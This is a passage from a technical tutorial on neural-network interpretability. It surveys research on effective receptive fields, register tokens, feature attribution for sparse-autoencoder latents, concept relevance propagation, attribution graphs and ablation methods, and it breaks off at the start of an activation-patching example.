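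The pixels in this field don't matter equally. Consider a single row of pixels and two layers, each adding up three neighbouring values. Five pixels can affect the result, and they do so through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. As layers accumulate, these counts approach a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the region with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field, and measure the effect by the gradient of the cell's activation with respect to each pixel. For n layers with equal weights and detectors of width k, the curve's standard deviation is

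√(n(k² − 1)/12)

For 20 layers of width 3, this is about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the effect comes from the central 15 of the 41 pixels in the theoretical field. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide, and the central 29 account for the same share. The effective field grows with the square root of the depth, so it takes up a smaller fraction of the theoretical field as layers are added.

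The derivation assumes equal or random weights, and training changes the result somewhat. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Training increased the diameter of the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already measured the same gap by covering parts of the image. They took the images that activated a unit most and slid an 11 by 11 pixel patch over each one, making about 5,000 altered copies per image, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed for each copy. In their scene classifier, the first pooling layer had a theoretical receptive field of 19 pixels and a measured one of about 18. By the last pooling layer, these were 195 and about 72 pixels.

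An enlarged activation map from a convolutional network therefore usually marks roughly the right part of the image. But both studies report averages over many images. On a single image, the map can still be off by a fair distance, because the pattern that activated a cell may lie near the edge of the cell's receptive field.

### Attention and background tokens

A vision transformer has no such limit. From the first attention block onward, every patch can attend to every other patch, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image. Each patch's vector starts with that patch's own content, but nothing in the architecture forces later layers to keep this content prominent.

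Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found image patches whose local information seems to get lost. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 2.37% of the output vectors were far longer than the rest. These outliers mostly came from background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

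Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches to find out what the long vectors contained. The probes predicted a normal patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time, and they reconstructed the outlier's pixels less well. But outliers were better for predicting properties of the whole image. Probes identified the aircraft model in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one outlier, compared with 17.1% from one random normal patch. For car models, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0% and 65.8%.

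Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise patches with little information of their own and reuse them to store information about the whole image. Probes show only that these patches contain that information, but this is enough to undermine the usual reading of an activation map, which is that a latent responds to the content of the patches where it is active. A latent that is active on a patch of sky may be responding to an aircraft elsewhere in the image.

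The remedy was to add a few extra vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch to the input sequence. Models trained with registers had no outliers at the output. With DINOv2, registers improved the score of a method for finding objects without labels, which relies on clean spatial maps, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the method did slightly worse, so the outliers aren't the only obstacle.

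Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four by default. It is less clear how much information they store. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that one constructed vector can reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, and suggests that their main role may be to hold large activations.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, found that registers carry information about colour across the image. They trained a network to rebuild photographs from DINOv2's patches and registers. When they combined the patches of one photograph with the registers from a version with altered colours, the average colour of the rebuilt image shifted towards that of the altered version. A feature on a register can therefore reflect the whole image without corresponding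 to a particular location in it.

### Attributing a feature to the input

Instead of assuming that a feature depends on the place where it is active, one can measure what it depends on. The methods from the previous section all need a single number to explain, and a feature's activation serves as well as a logit:

1. Choose a feature and a position in the layer where it is active, often the position of its highest activation.
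2. Treat the activation there as the output, and ignore all later layers.
3. Attribute it to the input with occlusion, integrated gradients, AttnLRP or another method. For an SAE latent, the backward pass starts at the latent, goes through the SAE's encoder, and continues through the model's earlier layers to the patches.

The procedure gives each input patch one score for one feature at one position. The occlusion experiment by Zhou and colleagues was an early version of it.

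The difference between the two maps is easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a latent's activation at a patch of floor is

ReLU(3 · face + 3 · pills + 0.5 · floor − 4)

where each quantity is 1 if that part of the photograph is visible and 0 if someone has covered it. With everything visible, the activation is 2.5. Covering the floor patch itself only lowers it to 2, while covering either the face or the pills lowers it to 0. If this is the latent's highest activation in the image, the activation map points to the floor, and the occlusion map points to the face and the pills.

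When a latent is inactive, the ReLU makes its gradient zero at every input position, so gradient methods need the value before the ReLU to explain why the latent is off.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) applied this procedure to SAE latents in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* and called it Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained one SAE for each of the 24 layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. They call CaFE's map of scores the feature's effective receptive field, although it describes one feature on one image and not an average as in Luo and colleagues' work.

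Han and colleagues' best-known example is a latent they named "Despair". In one photograph, its activation is highest on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlights spilled pills. They report that the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. The attribution map for another latent shows that it depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth it first seems to respond to, so "roaring face" is a better name.

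To test the maps, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of their scores, recording how quickly the latent's activation returned. At all the layers they report, ordering patches by attribution score restored the activation faster than ordering them by the latent's own activation. AttnLRP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. Attribution scores gave a small improvement even for latents whose activation maps looked sensible.

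Han and colleagues also estimated how often the activation map misleads. They checked the first 100 latents in each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the attribution map. Before layer 9, flagged latents were rare, and all were active only on the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and collects information for the final prediction. The flagged share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the flagged latents tended to represent abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

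The 14% is a rough figure. Han and colleagues made these judgements by hand and acknowledge that their judgements are subjective. The judgements also depend on the attribution map being right. With only 100 latents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 22%. The first 100 may also not be typical, because these were Matryoshka SAEs, whose training pushes the first latents in the dictionary to be more general than later ones. Still, even in the worst layer, the activation map pointed to a plausible place for most of the latents they inspected.

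These non-local latents may be related to the background outliers, since Darcet and colleagues saw outliers in OpenCLIP models of this size. The connection is untested because Han and colleagues don't report the lengths of the vectors on which the latents were active.

### A latent that fires because of earlier tokens

A feature in a language model is often active on the last token of a pattern that began several words earlier. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes CircuitLens, a method for finding the earlier parts of the pattern. CircuitLens works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a feed-forward block instead of rebuilding a layer's activations. Like an SAE latent, a transcoder feature i has encoder weights wᵢ that determine when it is active.

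For an attention head that carries information from an earlier token s to the current token t, the contribution of s to feature i is

aₜₛ · (wᵢ · vₛ)

Here aₜₛ is the attention weight and vₛ is the vector that the head adds for token s. The dot product is large only if this vector points in the direction that activates the feature, so the score avoids the main weakness of raw attention weights. CircuitLens keeps the head–token pairs with unusually high scores and hides the rest of the text. A second language model then describes what the remaining words have in common.

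For example, feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on tokens with no clear pattern, so a list of its top-activating tokens would not reveal what they have in common. But the tokens that contribute through attention show that each active token belongs to something that the text has already mentioned or marks as definite, with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

Such features may be common. In a related test, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used the model's weights to predict which tokens should activate a feature in any context, then checked the predictions by running the model. They confirmed such tokens for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The method may have failed on some of the other features, but the descriptions that others derived from activations were also worse for features without a confirmed token.

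One feature can also be active for different reasons in different texts. When the researchers grouped a feature's texts by which heads and earlier features had contributed to its activation, they found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. Looking for one common theme across all the texts would obscure the differences between these groups.

The formula takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to token s. The vector at token s may also hold information from earlier tokens, so finding where the pattern began would require tracing all the way back to the input.

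### The same place can hold several properties

Finding the patches that made a feature active doesn't tell us what in those patches it responds to. In the images that Bau and colleagues used, one pixel could be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. A patch of zebra stripes contains a texture, two colours and part of an animal, and a perfect attribution map would look the same whichever of these the feature responded to.

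Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such properties by changing the latent and turning the result back into a picture. Their method, RecSAEI, relies on an image decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild photographs from a vision transformer's patch vectors. It works as follows:

1. Find the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the latent's total activation on the image, with a minimum of four patches.
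2. On those patches, multiply the latent's activation by a factor γ. A γ of 0 removes the latent and a γ of 4 amplifies it. The patch vector h becomes h′ = h + (γ − 1) fᵢ(h) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction.
3. Run the remaining layer of the transformer and decode the patches into an image.
4. Compare the images for low and high γ.

One latent was active on the tails of birds. Judging by the images that activated it most strongly, it could have been responding to pale feathers, a particular tail pose or a bird in flight. Amplifying the latent turned the tail bright white, which favoured the pale-feather explanation.

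To test whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked it to predict which of two new images would activate the latent more. The two images were similar overall but differed strongly in that latent's activation. They tested 1,000 latents, with five image pairs each, for each combination of dataset and vision model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. "Top" means images with high activation, "bottom" means images with low activation, and "edits" means the decoded images.

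| Dataset and model | Text description | Top | Top + edits | Top + bottom | Top + bottom + edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
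| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding the edits to top and bottom images improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. In that same setting without bottom images, adding the edits reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the two images easier to tell apart. This could explain a small gain, but hardly a loss of 3.3 points.

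In every row, the simplest addition, showing images on which the latent is inactive, helped more than showing the edits. Each percentage has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the evidence that the edits help comes from the consistent small gains on birds and cars rather than from any single row.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases for an activation map. Gu and colleagues excluded latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so a latent like "Despair" might never have been tested.

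There is reason to interpret the edited pictures cautiously. When the researchers ran them through the vision model again, the activations of patch latents had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. This may be partly because the edit follows the latent's decoder direction, while the encoder weights determine its activation. The image decoder may also introduce other changes.

Latents on the class token have no activation map, so Gu and colleagues traced their activation backwards. They computed the gradient of the class-token latent's activation at each patch in the previous layer and selected the patches with most of the gradient. They then scored each patch latent by its activation times the gradient along its decoder direction. The activation term was needed because, when they ranked by gradient alone, 96% of the top 128 latents were inactive on the selected patches.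 Changing the latents with the highest combined scores altered the class-token latent about ten times as much, relative to the size of the edit, as changing random active ones.

In all three examples that Gu and colleagues decompose in detail, the same patch latent scored highest. Earlier work had named it "elsewhere". It is more active on the background than on the object, and they interpret it as a sign that an object is present. The usual heat map is scaled to the highest activation in the image, so this latent looks inactive on the object when it is only less active there.

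## How much does each internal feature contribute to a prediction?

One can cut a network at any layer and treat the features there as the input to the layers that follow. The rules for input positions then apply to features as well. Take one feature with activation a, hold the other features in its layer fixed, and write s(a) for the output, such as a logit or a margin. If s is smooth, setting the feature to zero gives

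s(0) = s(a) − a · s′(a) + ½a² · s″(c)

for some c between 0 and a. Dropping the last term leaves an estimate of how far the output would fall:

s(a) − s(0) ≈ a · s′(a)

This is activation times gradient, so the contribution rule from the zebra example is also a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. It uses the slope at the current activation a and ignores any curvature between a and 0. The estimate is exact when s changes linearly between 0 and a, which is always true for last-layer features in a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of those features. In a deeper ReLU network, it is exact as long as lowering the feature to zero doesn't switch any later ReLU on or off.

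If the baseline is a′ instead of zero, the factor a becomes a − a′. When a′ is the feature's activation on another input, researchers call the method attribution patching.

For SAE latents, the calculation is cheap even with millions of them. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activation vector x, which takes one backward pass. Raising latent i by one unit moves x by its decoder direction dᵢ, so the latent's contribution is

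fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · g)

The reconstruction error e also has a contribution, e · g. If this is large compared with the latents' contributions, the output depends on something the dictionary leaves out.

### Integrating along a path

Activation times gradient fails on the capped unit described earlier, where the output stops rising before the unit does. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, is the analogue of integrated gradients for hidden features. It moves the input along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input and adds up the changes in the output that pass through the feature. For a feature y, with α running from 0 to 1 along the line,

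conductance(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

In the capped example, the unit goes from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The unit rises by 1 on the first half, so its conductance is 1, which is also the effect of removing it.

The conductances of all the features in a layer add up to s(x) − s(x′), provided that every route from the input to the output goes through that layer. But a single feature's conductance need not equal the effect of removing it. Suppose the output is the product of two features, which rise in proportion from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3. Each feature then has a conductance of 3, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 6.

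| | Capped unit | Product of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 6 |
| Fall after setting one feature to zero | 1 | 6, 6 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 6, 6 |
| Conductance | 1 | 3, 3 |

For the product, activation times gradient gives the exact effect of setting either feature to zero, because the output is linear in each feature while the other stays fixed. Conductance instead divides the output of 6 between the two features. Conductance equals the effect of replacing a feature when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and the baseline input gives each feature its replacement value.

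Conductance also depends on how the model behaves at points between the baseline and the input. A feature that is inactive on both may be active on a half-dimmed version of the photograph, and can then have a nonzero conductance. This score is misleading for someone who wants to know what removing the feature would do, because removing a feature that is inactive on the input doesn't change the prediction.

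### Crossing positions with channels

In a convolutional layer, activation times gradient gives one number for every channel at every position. For a single prediction, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* sums these numbers over channels to get a map of positions, and over positions to get a score for each channel.

The numbers before adding can reveal something that neither sum does. Suppose a classifier looks at a muddy zebra, and two channels contribute to the margin between "zebra" and "horse" as follows:

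| | Flank | Legs | Meadow | Channel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Brown hair | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Position's total | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A heat map of the position totals would leave the legs as blank as the meadow, even though the legs contain evidence for both animals and removing either channel there would change the margin by 2.

The positions in this table are cells of a hidden layer, and a cell can respond to something elsewhere in the photograph, so mapping cells to pixels takes another step. Achtibat and colleagues credit the article with informally demonstrating such a step, but object that it relies on a linear approximation of the relation between the hidden layer and the input, which may be far from linear.

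### Concept Relevance Propagation

Their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), carries LRP's backward redistribution of the output score through one chosen feature at a time:

1. Run the classifier on an image and choose a class. Give that class's output its logit as relevance, and give every other output zero.
2. Propagate relevance backwards with LRP to the layer of interest. Every cell of the layer now has a relevance.
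3. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions. The sum is the channel's score, and it can be negative.
4. Choose a channel and set the relevance of all the others in the layer to zero.
5. Continue LRP from there to the pixels. The result is a heat map of the evidence that reached the class through this channel.

LRP conserves relevance from layer to layer, so the pixels of the heat map add up to the channel's score. Because each backward step is linear in the relevance it distributes, the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. Keeping several channels in the same layer gives the sum of their maps, while keeping one channel in each of two layers gives only the relevance that passed through both.

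An ordinary heat map can mislead readers about which feature matters most. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the heat map is brightest around the eye. The channel for fur has a higher total relevance than the one for eyes, but that relevance is spread over a much larger area. If fur had a relevance of 6 spread over 3,000 pixels and eyes had a relevance of 2 spread over 100, each eye pixel would be ten times as bright as each fur pixel.

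CRP also helps show what the classifier used in the photograph of the northern flicker, where the ordinary heat map only highlighted the head. The most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's torso. A channel for red spots and one for black eyes accounted for much of the relevance on the head, and the red-spot channel also picked up a red stripe in the tail. The researchers named these features by interpreting example images, so the names are less certain than the scores.

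In another case, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks". The five most relevant channels seemed to respond to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water, but not to the trunks. These heat maps suggest that the classifier would struggle with a picture of trunks on a shop shelf, which is easy to test.

The method can also stop at a lower layer instead of continuing to the pixels, which shows which features in that layer contribute to a higher feature on a given image. On a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a channel for animals on branches got its relevance from channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and bright feathers. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also uses relevance between features, with LRP starting at a hidden neuron that detects ears. One earlier neuron was strongly active on the ears and another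 on the background, but only the first was relevant to the ear detector. *VITAL* generates pictures of what a neuron responds to, and weighting activations by their relevance keeps much of the irrelevant background out.

The LRP rules determine how well CRP's scores predict the effect of removing a feature. Achtibat and colleagues use the ε rule in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which makes relevance there close to activation times gradient. In most of the convolutional layers, they use a rule that passes relevance back only along positive terms. This rule gives cleaner maps, but its scores for earlier layers are no longer first-order estimates of the effect of zeroing a feature.

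They tested the ranking in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, by setting the layer's 512 channels to zero in order of relevance. They used 250 images that the model classified with a probability above 50%. Removing the 14 most relevant channels lowered the model's confidence by 85% on average, and removing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels, the confidence stayed above 15% of its original value until only about four channels were left, partly because the first channels removed had counted against the class. About 300 of the 512 channels contributed nothing to an average prediction, so anyone trying to understand one prediction can ignore most of the layer.

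### Features that fire together and count in opposite directions

Achtibat and colleagues found the four filters for buttons and keys described earlier while looking for redundant channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 model. They collected example images for every channel, measured how similar the activation maps of any two channels were on each other's examples, and grouped the channels by this similarity. Filters 7, 94, 357 and 446 were in one cluster, together with others that respond to small tiles and roofing shingles.

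CRP gives a reason to keep the filters in this cluster separate, which their activations alone do not. Filters 7 and 94 count for "remote control" and against "laptop", and filter 357 does the opposite. Merging the cluster into a single "button" feature would shorten the list of features, but it would also add these contributions together and partly cancel them, which would hide the evidence the classifier uses to tell the two devices apart.

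In the watermark case, the heat map for "safe" on a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band in the middle of the picture, where there was a faint watermark. To find the features behind it, the researchers added up each channel's relevance over that band alone. The most relevant channels responded to thin white strokes.

Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters had helped the model to recognise the safe, but it still gave the right label without them. They conclude that the model would also work on safes without a watermark. One photograph is weak evidence for this. The watermark was also still in the picture, and other filters may have carried some information about it.

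The researchers also searched in the other direction, for classes that rely on one of these filters, number 361. Besides "safe", they found "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and the training images for all of these classes included similar watermarks. But the filter was also relevant to "puma", where it detected the whiskers, and to "spider web". Deleting it would therefore remove a bad cue from some classes and a good one from others. The researchers suggest correcting it only for the classes where it is misused.

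### Choosing examples by activation or by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues propose describing a feature by the images on which its relevance is highest, rather than those on which its activation is highest. They call this relevance maximization. Relevance can be computed for each image's own class or for any other class, so one feature can have a different set of examples for each class that uses it.

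The images that activate a feature most can differ from those where it is most relevant, because a later unit may block a strong activation. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On one image, x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 12, so the result is 0 and neither feature gets any relevance from this unit. On another, x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 1, so the result is 3. We would choose the first image as an example for x₁ if we ranked by activation, but the second if we ranked by relevance.

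For filter 361, the images with the highest activation showed spider webs and whiskers, while those with the highest relevance mostly showed written characters. Someone who looked only at the high-activation images would have concluded that the filter detects thin white lines and probably missed the watermarks.

Another filter, which responds to cars and to coarse patterns, was most active on images of brightly coloured vehicles, bananas and artichokes. It was most relevant to the prediction on images of alligators, limousines and crocodiles. On the alligator image where it was most relevant, it ranked second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total relevance (ignoring signs). On the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

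Across the layers of VGG-16, the example images selected by activation and those selected by relevance overlapped by less than 30% on average. The selection also depends on whether a channel's values are summed over positions or only the highest is used. For example, one channel mattered most for bow ties and similar clothing. Summed relevance, maximum relevance and maximum activation all selected pictures of ties for it, but summed activation selected round shapes and orange things. Relevance was generally less sensitive than activation to whether the sum or the maximum was used.

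Achtibat and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.111 between mean activation and mean relevance across the neurons of a single channel in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. Those neurons all apply the same detector at different positions, so the places where this channel is most active, on average, are not the places where it matters most. This result does not show whether the most active channels are the most relevant ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because they compared filters and found a correlation of 0.07 between activation and the effect of removal. When Achtibat and colleagues followed one strongly active neuron across many images, the correlation was 0.547, so activation does carry some information about relevance.

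Ranking images by relevance also introduces a bias. Relevance starts from the logit, so images that the model classifies with great confidence tend to rank highest. This does little harm when all the images come from the model's training data, but images from elsewhere may never be selected unless each image's relevance is first divided by its total. The researchers recommend looking at both the most activating and the most relevant images, which seems right, because activation shows what can make a feature fire, while relevance shows when the model uses that activation.

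### Attribution graphs

In a language model, a feature's contribution may pass through many later features before it reaches a logit. An attribution graph lists these steps for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every attention weight and every scaling factor in the normalisation layers.
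2. Replace each feed-forward block with transcoder features, which imitate the block's output. Add an error term wherever the imitation is off, so that the replaced model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Hold the recorded attention weights and scaling factors fixed.
4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature, token and error term on every later active feature and on the logits of the likeliest next tokens.
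5. Discard the weak connections and read the rest as a graph, from the tokens to the logits.

After step 3, only the features themselves are nonlinear. Everything between them is a fixed linear map, which we can write as M. The direct effect of feature i on a later feature j is then

fᵢ · (wⱼ · M dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and wⱼ the direction that feature j reads. This is activation times gradient again, with the later feature's score before its ReLU as the output. Because the map is linear, the direct effects of all the sources add up exactly to that score, apart from a constant offset.

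In an invented example, the prompt is "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A feature for the country has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature that promotes "Turkish". A feature for languages has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same later feature. With an offset of −0.2, the later feature's score is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 3. Its weight to the logit for "Turkish" is 0.6, so it adds 1.8 to that logit. According to the graph, removing the country feature would lower the score from 3 to 1 and the logit by 1.2.

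The graph exactly describes the replaced model on this one prompt, but it may not match how the original model responds to an intervention. Removing the country feature might change where the attention heads attend, and the graph holds attention fixed. The graph also shows what the error terms affect but not what produced them.

### When the set of active features changes

Even if attention doesn't change, many dictionaries pose another difficulty because they use a stricter rule than ReLU to decide which features are active. If the "Turkish" feature needed a score of at least 1.5 to be active, lowering its score to 1 would switch it off, and the logit would fall by 1.8 instead of 1.2.

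*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k latents with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2, and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The second latent drops out, so its activation falls from 3 to 0, and the third enters at 3. But a graph that covers only the latents that were active before the intervention predicts a fall of 0.1 in the second and no change in the third. Whether an intervention switches a latent on or off depends on how far the latent's score is from the cutoff, which Li calls its margin (a different quantity from the margin between two classes).

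Li used pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Removing one latent in the first layer changed which latents were active in the second in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. In those cases, the latents that turned on or off accounted for most of the total change. Li scored each prediction by dividing the size of its error by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1. On the main pair, the standard graph had a median score of 0.739, which is not much better than predicting no change.

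Li's remedy, the margin graph, keeps the predicted score of every latent, including the inactive ones, adds the predicted changes, and then applies the TopK rule again. This reduced the median error to 0.121. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the layer between the two SAEs. The prediction would be exact if that layer were linear along the path of the intervention.

The standard graph's error depends on the SAE. For two pairs on the same layers of the same model, it was 0.794 with TopK and 0.075 with ReLU, whose latents enter or leave at an activation of zero and so don't jump. The error also depends on the intervention. Reducing a latent by a tenth instead of removing it lowered the error on the main pair to 0.017. Dictionaries with a fixed threshold for each latent, as in the "Turkish" example, also have jumps, but Li measured only TopK and ReLU.

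The strongest reason to keep the standard graph is that it predicted the model's output better in Li's own test. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the logit difference between the verb form that agrees with its subject and the one that doesn't. Over 4,893 interventions, the standard graph's predictions of the change in this difference were off by 0.146 on average, and the margin graph's by 0.285. The margin graph was much better at predicting which latents change, but its error on the output was larger than the 0.237 that would have come from predicting no change.

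The SAE's reconstruction error explains this. When one latent replaces another, the decoded activation jumps. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the decoded change from latents entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activations. The reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test held it fixed. Much of the switching is therefore a change in how the SAE represents the activation, which itself changes less.

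The error from the same omission accumulates over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later by translating the effect into latents at the layer in between. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Taking the derivative through both layers at once, without translating into latents, reduced the error to 0.053. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are less prone to this error, because transcoders leave the residual stream in place and a feature can act directly on another many layers later.

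Li's results come from small models and from SAEs on the residual stream, so they don't show how large these errors are in attribution graphs of large models. They do show that a graph can be a fair guide to which features contributed to a logit and still be a poor guide to which features would be active after an intervention. For the second use, Li recommends keeping every latent's predicted score and applying the TopK rule again. Rerunning the model is the better choice for anyone who needs only the changed activations. It was also faster on an A100 graphics card, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one position, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

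## How does one test a feature's use by removing or changing it?

The contributions in the previous section estimate what would happen if a feature changed. An intervention makes the change and measures the result. The procedure is the same for a neuron, an SAE latent or a whole attention head:

1. Choose the inputs, for example 50 photographs on which the feature is strongly active.
2. Choose the output to measure, such as the margin between two classes.
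3. Choose the feature and the positions at which to change it.
4. Choose the value that will replace its activation.
5. Run the model on each input as usual. Then run it again, overwrite the activation and let the later layers recompute.
6. Repeat the experiment with a control, such as another feature that is about equally active, and compare the effects.

Almost any change to a layer disturbs the output a little, so the effect of removing or changing a feature is informative only if it is larger than the effect of a similar change elsewhere.

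### Removing units from a scene classifier

Overall accuracy can hide a feature's effect, because the feature may matter to only a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore also measures how much removing a unit (a channel) lowers accuracy on each class. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.05 points.

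*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied this idea to the scene classifier described earlier, which has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The researchers set units to zero without retraining the network, then tested how well it could tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

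When the other 492 units were removed instead, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

For ski resorts, the researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on other images, so the result isn't an accident of which images they tested. The result shows that the network depends on these units, but not that it does so because they detect snow or trees. The labels "snow" and "tree" come from the units' activation maps.

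### What to put in the feature's place

Setting a feature to zero is only one way to remove it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices and add the last one in this table:

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What does the activation add, compared with none at all? |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over many inputs | What does this input's difference from the average add? |
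| Resample ablation | The feature's value on a random other input | Does the output depend on the feature matching this input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a similar input without the property of interest | Does the feature carry that property to the output? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the output least, on average | How well could the model do without information from this feature? |

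Zero has no special meaning for many features. If a neuron's activation is normally close to 5, a value of 0 is as unusual as a value of 10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant transformer component can push later components outside their usual range, because they share the residual stream. Zero is a more natural choice for SAE latents, because most of them are zero on any given input.

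The mean can be unusual too. If a feature is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, which never occurs. Resampling always uses a value that the model produces, but this value carries information about another input, so later layers receive a mixture of information about both inputs.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the feature was contributing. Their optimal constant minimizes spoofing, because no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average.

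They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a resampled value and 33.0% as much as using the mean. So in this test, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself rather than from the lost information.

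Optimal ablation takes extra computation because one has to find each component's constant by gradient descent. The constant also depends on the whole set of prompts, so the method is better suited to finding what a task requires than to explaining one prediction.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second input, which usually differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

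1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
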